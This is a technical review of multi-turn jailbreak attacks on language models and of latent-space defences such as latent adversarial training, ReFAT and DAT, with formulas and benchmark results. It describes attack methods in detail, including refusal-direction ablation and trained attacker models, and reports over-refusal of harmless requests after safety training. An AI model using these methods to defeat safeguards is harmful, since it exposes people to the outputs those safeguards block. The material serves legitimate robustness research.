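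Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, Crescendo and three other multi-turn attacks under the same fixed limits on turns, retries, calls to the target and sampled strategies. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also changed the measured success rates. When they swapped individual components between attacks, the way an attack writes its messages accounted for most of the variation, and elaborate planning mattered less. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival methods that invent new strategies for each request, if the rest of the attack was good.

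They then combined strong components of Crescendo and X-Teaming into a new attack, which beat both on 19 of 21 target models. This result supports the component analysis, since a wrong account of what made the attacks work would be unlikely to produce a better one so consistently.

### Which turns produce the success

X-Teaming relies on general-purpose models following instructions, while other researchers train a dedicated red-team model with reinforcement learning. The model holds several practice conversations about the same request, a judge scores the results, and training makes the messages from the better conversations more likely. The usual version gives every message in a conversation equal credit, even if some contributed nothing. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to assign credit turn by turn in *Not All Turns Matter*.

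They take a conversation in which the attack succeeded, remove one earlier exchange, and have the target answer the attacker's unchanged final message again. They call the removed turn critical if the new answer is harmless and redundant if it is still harmful. By this test, 47.1% of the turns before the last were critical and 52.9% were redundant.

The test can err in both directions. A model's answers vary, so a new answer may be harmless by chance and make a useless turn look critical. If two exchanges do the same job, the attack still works when either one is removed, so both look redundant even though it needs one of them. The percentages are therefore rough estimates at best, but they suggest that many successful conversations contain padding.

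Their program, TRACE, converts the test into weights for training. In a successful conversation with $T$ turns, each turn $t$ before the last receives the weight

$$m_t=(1-\lambda)+\lambda(T-1)\frac{\exp(z_t)}{\sum_{s<T}\exp(z_s)}$$

$z_t$ measures how much less harmful the final answer becomes without turn $t$, relative to the other turns in the conversation. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the weights can depart from equal credit. For example, if three earlier turns have $z$ values of 1, 0 and −1 and $\lambda=0.5$, their weights are about 1.50, 0.87 and 0.64, compared with 1 each under equal credit.

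Failed conversations need a different rule because they contain no successful attack to analyse. He and colleagues found that successful attacks usually begin with safe messages and become more harmful later, while failed ones often reveal the harmful goal too early or never reach it. TRACE assigns more blame to messages that are off topic or unusually harmful or mild for their stage. It also penalises messages that draw a refusal.

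He and colleagues tested the result on three open models with requests from three benchmarks, allowing one conversation of up to five turns per request. The untrained attacker, a model with 3 billion parameters, had an average success rate of 29.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, raising the rate to 72.4%, and turn-level credit with the refusal penalty raised it to 85.0%. A version trained against two targets together reached 87.1%, compared with 70.0% for the best earlier method based on reinforcement learning. It also worked on commercial models that it had not trained against, succeeding on 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 93.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro when allowed five attempts per request.

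### Counting only complete answers

AMT-X, the program by Shen and colleagues whose lenient and strict scores appeared earlier, mainly changes the criteria for success, whereas credit assignment makes the attack more successful. Its attack runs in five phases, which explore what the target can do, provoke a refusal, challenge the refusal as inconsistent, recast the request as legitimate work and then ask for a complete answer. A jury of three language models from different families debates each reply and checks it against a checklist.

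Three items on the list are critical: the answer must be complete, contain real values instead of placeholders, and give specific details that a person could follow. The lenient rule counts an answer as a success if it meets any one of these, while the strict rule requires all three. The strict rule lowered the success rate by 19 to 33 percentage points, so many of the apparent jailbreaks lacked at least one critical item.

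The attacking program receives the jury's scores and checklist results during the conversation. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would not usually have this help. They also did not run Crescendo, ActorAttack or X-Teaming under the same jury, so these figures don't show whether AMT-X is a stronger attack or how far the others' results would fall under the strict rule.

A further experiment stopped the attack early at three points. The lenient success rate was 28.6% when the attack ended after provoking a refusal, 35.7% when it also challenged the refusal, and 97.6% when it then recast the request, the same as in the full attack. The recasting phase normally has a budget of two messages, so the number of tries is unlikely to explain the jump, and the wording of the recast request probably mattered more. But Shen and colleagues ran each shortened version only once, and the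 experiment doesn't show whether the recast request would have worked equally well as an opening message.

### Crescendo on scientific requests

Older attacks such as Crescendo can still produce very high violation rates. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 3,000 hazardous requests from six scientific fields and tested Crescendo on a smaller set of 300. They used GPT-4.1 as the attacker, allowed at most five turns and two backtracks, and measured the share of replies that violated a safety policy.

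| Target model | No attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.463 | 0.927 |
| o4-mini | 0.250 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.803 | 0.953 |

The result for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is the most striking. Jiang and colleagues also tried three single-prompt attacks on it with the same smaller set, and none pushed the violation rate above 0.30. The single-prompt attacks were fixed techniques, while Crescendo used another model to adapt its messages to the replies, so the gap seems to be strong evidence for multi-turn attacks but may partly reflect that adaptation. On Llama 4 Maverick, a ready-made GCG suffix raised the rate from 0.28 to 0.88 without any conversation.

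These rates are also much higher than Crescendo's results elsewhere, such as its 28.7% average in the five-turn test by He and colleagues. One likely reason is the choice of requests, since models answered a quarter or more of the scientific ones with no attack. Another is the judging. Jiang and colleagues count any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct, so many of these replies might not count as successes under a strict rule like AMT-X's.

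### Does the conversation itself matter?

A conversation gives the attacker more chances as well as more context. If a single prompt works 10% of the time, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A fair test of whether conversation is itself a weakness would give two attackers the same number of messages and the same feedback, but wipe the conversation history after each message for one of them. Most published comparisons don't do this.

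In the results from He and colleagues, the answer depends heavily on the target. The table gives success rates on HarmBench with one attempt per request. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, are single-turn methods, and the others could use up to five turns.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.6% | 35.2% | 3.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 71.1% | 46.5% | 3.8% |
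| Crescendo | 64.2% | 22.6% | 10.7% |
| ActorAttack | 34.6% | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | 46.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| TRACE (two training targets) | 90.6% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

On the first two models, AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack, succeeded more often than the multi-turn attacks Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, single-turn attacks almost always failed, while ActorAttack and X-Teaming succeeded on more than a third of requests. Conversation seems to help most against models that already resist single prompts well, though some of the differences may come from the methods making different numbers of calls to the target. TRACE had much higher success rates, but it had trained on two of these targets and the single-turn methods in the table had no comparable training, so its advantage may not come from conversation.

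Li and colleagues come closer to a fair experiment by comparing attacks that organise a harmful goal across turns with matched increases in context length or number of queries. Organising the goal mattered more than either increase. This is direct evidence that multi-turn attacks don't work merely by trying more often, although the study tested only representative attacks that run in a single conversation. A test by He and colleagues also supports this conclusion. When they removed one earlier exchange and left the attacker's final message unchanged, the attack often failed.

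*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful goals and finds that multi-turn attacks expose more failures. This is weaker evidence because each attack gets one attempt, but a multi-turn attempt can include six messages instead of one.

Other experiments found little benefit from extra turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to talk another AI agent into breaking its rules. On the hardest tasks, peak success during training was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-turn attacker could write a longer message, but both versions settled on prompts of about 70 tokens. The attacker had apparently found short instructions that worked immediately, so further turns added little.

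An attack can also be allowed several turns but rarely need them. *PsychJail* (2026) describes a persuasion attack with up to five turns, tested on four models. The median successful attack worked on the first message, and the average success came between turns 1.20 and 1.37, depending on the model. Most of the later messages in its conversations came after the target had complied. Such an attack is multi-turn only in what the attacker was allowed to do, so its success rate is poor evidence that a model's safeguards weaken over a conversation.

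Averages can also hide differences between techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can get AI agents to make unauthorised payments. Across seven categories of attack at the middle difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,200 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,400 multi-turn attempts, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the success rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from one category, in which a cluster of sessions used forged receipts. The other six categories together had 9 single-turn successes and 18 multi-turn ones, out of more than 34,000 attempts of each kind. *APort Vault* warns against generalising from payments to other attacks, but its breakdown by category is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much conversation helps an attacker.

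## Latent adversarial training: the method and its first tests

Training a model against one kind of jailbreak often gives it little protection against others, as R2D2's failure against TurboFuzzLLM showed. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is an attempt to train against many attacks at once without knowing what they look like. It alters the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into a reply, while leaving the prompt itself unchanged. It then trains the model to refuse despite this change.

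### Why perturb activations?

The case for LAT starts from the hypothesis that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in support. Other groups had brought back suppressed behaviour by deleting some of a model's weights or by fine-tuning it on a few examples. One group likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. On this view, a jailbreak is any input that gets past the wrapper, and there may be far too many such inputs to list.

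A perturbed activation can represent many such inputs. Each layer of a transformer reads and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for every token, and the prompt can affect later layers only through these vectors. If two prompts produce the same vectors at some layer, the model processes them identically from there on. So if a model refuses whenever its vectors are close to those a plain harmful request produces, it will also refuse any jailbreak that leads to such vectors, including one nobody has written yet. Casper and colleagues add that models represent concepts more abstractly and compactly in their activations than in text. A search through activations may therefore find failures that a search through prompts would miss.

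Many perturbed states, however, correspond to no possible prompt, so part of the training goes into resisting attacks that can't happen. A jailbreak template may also add hundreds of tokens to a request, while LAT changes only the vectors of the tokens already there. Real jailbreaks may therefore end up too far from the original request for the training to cover them.

The idea behind latent adversarial training is older than the jailbreaks of 2023. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody knows the factors, so ordinary adversarial training could never produce the input. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a kind of input without writing one, and Hubinger developed the proposal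 further.

In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed letting the adversary change the model's activations directly. If the model reacts to the factors, something like a switch inside it should turn on when they appear, and the adversary only has to flip it.

Jermyn also pointed out that an unrestricted adversary always succeeds. To make a model write a forbidden word, the adversary can push the final activations towards that word, and training against such an attack does nothing for safety. Jermyn suggested preventing the adversary from changing the last few layers and limiting both the number of activations it can change and the size of each change. Later experiments relied mostly on a size limit.

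### The objective and its two adversaries

The method treats the model as two functions in sequence. The function $f_\theta$ turns the text into activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ turns those activations into the output. LAT adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ between them and trains the weights $\theta$ to give the right output anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon$$

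Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is the refusal it should receive, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the refusal is unlikely. The length of the perturbation is at most $\epsilon$. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but perturbs $x_i$ itself, before $f_\theta$ is applied.

An untargeted adversary picks the perturbation that makes the refusal as unlikely as possible:

$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\ y_i\big)$$

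A targeted adversary picks the one that makes a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\ \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

An untargeted adversary may succeed by making the model write nonsense, which is a failure to refuse but not a harmful one. Learning to resist that is of little use against jailbreaks. A targeted adversary is optimised to produce the specific failure the developer fears. The developer has to supply examples of harmful answers, but still doesn't need the prompts that would elicit them.

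### An invented example

Suppose a model's state at some layer is just two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the model refuses whenever the score $3h_1+4h_2$ is above zero. A harmful request produces the state (0.4, 0.2), which gives a score of 2. The model's margin is therefore 2, the amount the score can fall before the model complies.

Now let the adversary move the state by a distance of up to 0.5. The most damaging move is directly against the weights (3, 4), and it lowers the score by

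$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_2=0.5\times\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=0.5\times5=2.5$$

The worst-case perturbation, (−0.3, −0.4), lowers the score from 2 to −0.5, and the model complies. If training raises the score before the perturbation to 3 with the same weights, the worst case lowers it to 0.5 and the model still refuses. Doubling the weights would not have worked, because it would have doubled the worst-case drop along with the score.

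The model with a margin of 3 is safe against every perturbation up to 0.5, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger ones. A jailbreak that moved the state by 0.7 in the worst direction would lower the score by 3.5 and succeed. The developer chose the bound, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. A larger bound would cover this jailbreak too, but a large enough bound would also cover the states of harmless requests, which the model should answer.

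In a real network, even the guarantee inside the bound doesn't hold. The later layers are not linear, so a search may miss the worst perturbation, and the training data contain only some of the possible requests. Casper and colleagues also found it difficult to interpret a given perturbation size or to find a principled way to choose one. In practice, researchers try several sizes and keep the one that works best.

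### First tests with an untargeted adversary

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on models that classify images, classify text and generate text. They planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data while perturbing either the input or a hidden layer. For the text models, perturbing the input meant perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They also tried random perturbations of the hidden layer to check whether these would have the same effect as adversarial ones.

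LAT did best on images, where it gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than either alternative, both against the trojans and against 18 kinds of attack absent from training. On text classification, its advantage over embedding perturbations was only about 1% by the researchers' measure.

In text-generation tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset but worse with another. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan harder to remove. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their study gives a reason to try LAT against jailbreaks but no evidence that it works.

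### Training on perturbed embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) did test jailbreaks, but perturbed only the embeddings. In the notation above, $f_\theta$ then only looks up a vector for each token. The adversary is targeted, and its main advantage is speed. Embeddings vary continuously, like pixel values, so ten gradient steps are enough to find a damaging perturbation. Each step takes one forward pass, which runs the model, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce an attack in text.

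Xhonneux and colleagues estimate the saving over a whole training run at a factor of 299. They assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe a run of 500. The factor may therefore be too high, though the saving would still be large.

More importantly, training on perturbed embeddings also protected the models against attacks written in text. In a small test on the open model Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded on 4 of 40 requests after this training, compared with 16 of 40 after R2D2. A control experiment on Google's small Gemma model supports the result, since the same fine-tuning without perturbations did not make the model any more robust. However, with the main version of the method, PAIR still succeeded often against two of the five models, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B.

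Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's vulnerability to embedding attacks and its vulnerability to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what one would get from only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising the bound on perturbations during training made models more robust but less useful, as one would expect from the invented example. At one extreme, the model was highly robust but no longer useful at all.

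Theorists have since tried to explain why the protection carries over to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on how badly a simplified, linear transformer can perform under attacks on its input. The bound falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have put some text attacks back into the training with little extra computation. This suggests that perturbed embeddings don't fully replace text attacks.

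### One training step with a targeted adversary

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied a targeted adversary to the deeper layers. Each example in their safety data contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They generated the requests with the open model Mistral 7B, starting from AdvBench. They generated the harmful answers with Zephyr 7B, which its developers had tuned to be helpful, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

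A training step begins with the attack. The weights stay fixed while the program searches for a perturbation that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P\big(\tilde{y}\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(y\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is small when the harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ is likely, and the second is small when the refusal $y$ is unlikely. This adversary therefore also makes the refusal less likely, as an untargeted one would.

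The search uses projected gradient descent. The program computes how the loss changes with each component of $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. If $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the program shrinks it to that length. It repeats this process several times. In the invented example, if a step took $\delta$ to (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, the program would shrink it to (−0.3, −0.4).

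Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream only at the prompt's tokens. They search for a perturbation that makes the model more likely to give the harmful answer, then train the model to refuse with the same perturbation applied. Perturbing the answer's tokens would tie the perturbation to either the harmful answer or the refusal, but it has to be used with both.

They perturb four layers at once, spaced roughly evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. In their experience, this usually worked better than perturbing one layer. The jailbreak experiments used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, so layer 30 is close to the output, where Jermyn had advised against letting the adversary interfere. The size limit there has to prevent the adversary from winning too easily.

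The program then keeps the perturbation fixed and updates the weights to lower a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}=-\log P\big(y\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)-\log\Big(1-P\big(\tilde{y}\mid g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The first two terms are the attack loss with the answers swapped, so they push the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests without perturbation, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

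Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of this last term. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. For Llama 3, they instead used a penalty that grows as the model's predicted probabilities on ordinary requests move away from those it gave before training, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty generally preserved the model's abilities better, perhaps because fine-tuning a capable model on mediocre conversations makes it imitate them.

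The next step starts with a new search, because the update has changed the model and the old perturbation may no longer be the most damaging.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their tests on two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their full method combined refusal training with perturbations of both the embeddings and the deeper layers. For each method, they trained three models with different random seeds and averaged the results.

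They used six attacks, beginning with plain harmful requests. Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that a refusal would have to contradict them. PAIR, described earlier, rewrites the prompt in readable language. AutoPrompt, which is older than GCG, also uses gradients to choose tokens. The other two were GCG itself and GCG combined with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

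StrongREJECT's automatic grader, based on GPT-4o, scored the replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lower scores are better on the attacks, and higher scores are better on the two tests of ordinary ability: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which tests general conversation.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
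| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

The full method reduced the prefilling score from 0.488 to 0.068 and the GCG score from 0.197 to 0.009. Ordinary refusal training on the new data accounts for 84% of both reductions. The perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, where refusal training alone did not help. For prefilling and GCG, the difference between the full method and refusal training alone is about two and a half times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only three runs of each.

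However, the full method also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.5 percentage points. It hardly changed how often the model complied with harmless requests, although the researchers measured this on a small test of their own.

The Llama 3 experiment also can't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not test that model with embedding perturbations alone. They made this comparison on Llama 2, where the full method was the most robust on average. This is the best evidence in the study that perturbing deeper layers as well as the embeddings improves robustness more than perturbing the embeddings alone.

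On Llama 2, they also compared the full method with R2D2. The full method did as well or better on all but one of the measures, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes. It used only about 36 times less processor time, because a GPU can process many of R2D2's candidate suffixes in parallel. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs for less than 12 hours, so the full method must have needed less than about three hours on one GPU.

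A separate test on Llama 3 compared targeted and untargeted LAT. Untargeted LAT harmed the model's general abilities less. It was about as robust as targeted LAT, or slightly less so, against most attacks, but did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Both of these attacks push the model to start a compliant answer, as a targeted adversary does in training, so one would expect targeting to help most against them.

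### How far to trust the scores

Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of the graded replies by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks the grader counted as successes may have failed. The true success rates may therefore be lower than the table suggests. These errors don't necessarily make the defence look worse than it is, because they also affect the original model's scores. If a grader often mistakes long, evasive replies for compliance, training a model to give short refusals will lower the measured attack success rate even where the model was not giving harmful answers before.

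Scoring the replies with HarmBench's classifier gave much higher success rates. For the original Llama 3 model, PAIR's rate rose from 0.089 to 0.540 and GCG's from 0.197 to 0.596. Comparisons between methods remained similar, so the evidence that the full method improved robustness is stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate.

All six attacks were also variants of known single-turn techniques, and none was designed specifically to defeat LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but succeeded with a short, readable message that gave the request an innocent pretext. An automated attack might have found many more such messages. Researchers have since tested latent-trained models against human attackers.

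The method was also awkward to use, because results depended on the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size, and training could become unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues worked only with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters, and developers have long since replaced all of them with newer ones.

### Did the training remove the harmful abilities?

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested LAT on backdoors (another name for trojans) and on unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a model. In all five models with planted backdoors, adding LAT to a standard fine-tuning method greatly reduced harmful replies to the trigger, even when the researchers had no information about the trigger. In the unlearning experiments, LAT made hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking harder to recover. Repeated training on just two examples still reversed an average of 59.9% of the loss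 in test scores, compared with 74.7% without LAT.

The unlearning result bears on the method's underlying hypothesis, that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour. Two examples contain too little information to teach a model a whole subject, so much of the knowledge must have remained after the training. LAT had apparently suppressed this knowledge more thoroughly without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run the same test on their jailbreak-resistant models, and they say their results support the hypothesis but do not yet confirm it.

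## Later latent-space methods and the cost in over-refusal

Later papers aim to fix two faults in targeted LAT, one of which is over-refusal. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it on 130 harmless requests from OR-Bench in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10.0% of these requests before any extra training and 44.6% after targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues had seen hardly any change, but they used a small test of their own.

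The simulated failures also resemble one another too closely. For each request, targeted LAT searches for one perturbation that makes one pre-written harmful answer likely. Real jailbreaks get models to comply in many ways, for example in another language, in character or in computer code. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that training on similar failures leaves a model vulnerable to other kinds, and they want the training to simulate a wider range.

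### Removing the refusal direction

Some methods replace the search for a perturbation with a fixed rule. The rule relies on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To estimate this direction, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}h(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}h(x)$$

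$H$ and $B$ are sets of harmful and harmless requests, and $h(x)$ is the residual-stream vector at the last token of request $x$. If $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, then removing it, or "ablating" it, turns a state $h$ into

$$h'=h-(\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

The invented model from the discussion of LAT refuses whenever $3h_1+4h_2$ is above zero. Suppose its refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful request's state, (0.4, 0.2), has a component of 0.4 along that direction. Ablation subtracts this component, which an adversary who knows the direction can do without a search. The state moves to (0.16, −0.12), the score falls from 2 to 0, and the model stops refusing.

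*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses this ablation as the adversary in a method called ReFAT. ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests while ablating the direction on randomly chosen training passes. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. A training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

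They first checked whether real jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction. Successful prompts from four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, moved the model's activations away from it. When the researchers restored the activations along this direction to their usual level for plain harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working, which is good evidence that the direction matters. Their claim that ablating it approximates the worst possible perturbation is less well supported, because they compared it only with 99 random directions, which are a weak baseline in a space with thousands of dimensions.

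On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ReFAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 29.9% to 11.5%, while LAT reduced it to 20.7%. GCG succeeded less often against LAT (9.1%) than against ReFAT (13.3%). Ablating the refusal direction at test time produced the largest difference, succeeding 10.4% of the time against ReFAT and 45.0% against LAT. ReFAT was trained on exactly this attack, so its result is unsurprising. LAT's result is more informative because it shows that a model can resist the perturbations found during its training and still fail against a simple one.

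Some GCG suffixes still worked against ReFAT when they led the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that these contexts differ greatly from the harmless instructions they used to estimate the refusal direction, and suggest using more varied ones.

DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, varies where the ablation happens. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the state becomes

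$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r^\top h_{l,t})\,\hat r$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches that equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If $p$ were 0.5, the program would ablate the direction at about a quarter of all layer-token pairs. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch back to refusing. The training therefore includes failures that begin partway through a reply, unlike ReFAT's.

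Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. They compute the refusal direction once, before training, because directions recomputed during training were unstable. But as the model learns to refuse without that direction, ablating it becomes an easier test, and the training attack does not target whatever the model now relies on instead.

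Yi and colleagues ablate only part of the direction. Their method, LATPC, compares pairs of harmful and harmless requests and keeps the coordinates in which the difference varies least from pair to pair. It then subtracts the average difference in those coordinates, scaled by a strength $\lambda$. Low variance doesn't always mean that a coordinate is important, since a coordinate that never differs between harmful and harmless requests also has low variance. LATPC worked best when it kept about 80% of the coordinates, so its adversary is not very different from ReFAT's.

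### Sampling more varied prompts

The set of training requests can also be too narrow. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained to resist optimised attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Perturbing the activations of a fixed set of requests covers only activations close to the originals, and those of a reworded request may lie further away.

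Their method, DAT, works backwards from harmful answers to prompts that might have produced them. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere, including the prompt before a given answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is better suited to predicting an answer from a prompt. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful replies from the target model. They then trained on these prompts with the embedding perturbations of Xhonneux and colleagues, without perturbing the deeper layers.

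They ran five attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any succeeded. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attacks broke 36% of behaviours after training with DAT, 88% after training with embedding perturbations alone and 94% after targeted LAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% with DAT and 93% with embedding perturbations alone.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from one attack, which samples its prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT's training does. On Llama, the other four attacks had success rates of 0% to 8% against DAT and 0% to 15% against targeted LAT. The result shows that earlier defences miss a class of readable prompts that DAT resists much better, but not how well DAT handles prompts from other sources. The five attacks did not include past-tense rewording or translation.

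With varied prompts but no perturbations, the diffusion attack succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt succeeded 88% of the time. With both parts of the method, the second attack never succeeded.

### Simulating jailbroken activations without a target

In an earlier paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, sought variety in the activations themselves. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small second network, $f$, to correct the activations while the model runs. The network assigns a number to each state, with higher numbers where the model refuses. The defence then moves the state uphill in several short steps:

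$$h^{(k+1)}=h^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. Training makes $f$ almost flat around harmless requests, so that they barely move, and steep around jailbroken states. The adversary simulates jailbroken states by searching for many different directions that cause large, consistent changes in a later layer when added to an early one. It also favours states where $f$ is still too flat to correct them. It needs neither jailbreak prompts nor harmful answers.

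To see whether the simulated states resemble real jailbreaks, the researchers took real activations from each of six attacks and found the ten directions that captured most of their variation. If $P_a$ projects a state onto the directions for attack $a$, the coverage of a simulated state $h$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}^a(h)=\frac{\|P_a h\|_2^2}{\|h\|_2^2}$$

They averaged this over the 20 simulated states with the highest values. On Llama-3-8B, coverage rose during training while the attacks became less successful. In a version that aimed at a fixed compliant opening, coverage soon levelled off and attacks remained more successful. This only weakly supports the case for variety, because coverage and robustness both change during training and would move together even if neither affected the other. The average also leaves out all but the top 20 states. The researchers describe coverage as an aid to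 interpretation, not proof of a cause.

### The nuclear-norm objective

*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* uses a similar adversary but goes back to training the model's own weights. The search starts with 64 random directions, $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$, each of length 1. For each direction $v_k$, it runs the model on a harmful request $x$, adds $v_k$ scaled by a strength $\lambda$ to every token's vector at layer 10, and records how much the state at layer 20 changes, $\Delta h(x,v_k)$. The reasoning is that shallow layers mainly represent what a request means, while deeper ones determine how the model responds.

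For each direction, the program averages the change over a batch of $N$ harmful requests, eight in the main experiments:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta h(x_i,v_k)$$

These averages form the columns of a matrix $C$. The search adjusts the directions to make the nuclear norm of $C$ as large as possible:

$$\|C\|_*=\sum_j \sigma_j$$

The $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $C$, which measure how far its columns extend along a set of perpendicular axes.

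Making the columns longer raises the nuclear norm. A column is long only if the direction causes large changes that agree across requests. Suppose a direction shifts the state by (3, 0) on each of two requests. The column is the average of these shifts, (3, 0), which has length 3. If the shifts were (3, 0) and (−3, 0), they would cancel and the column would have length zero, even though each shift is just as large.

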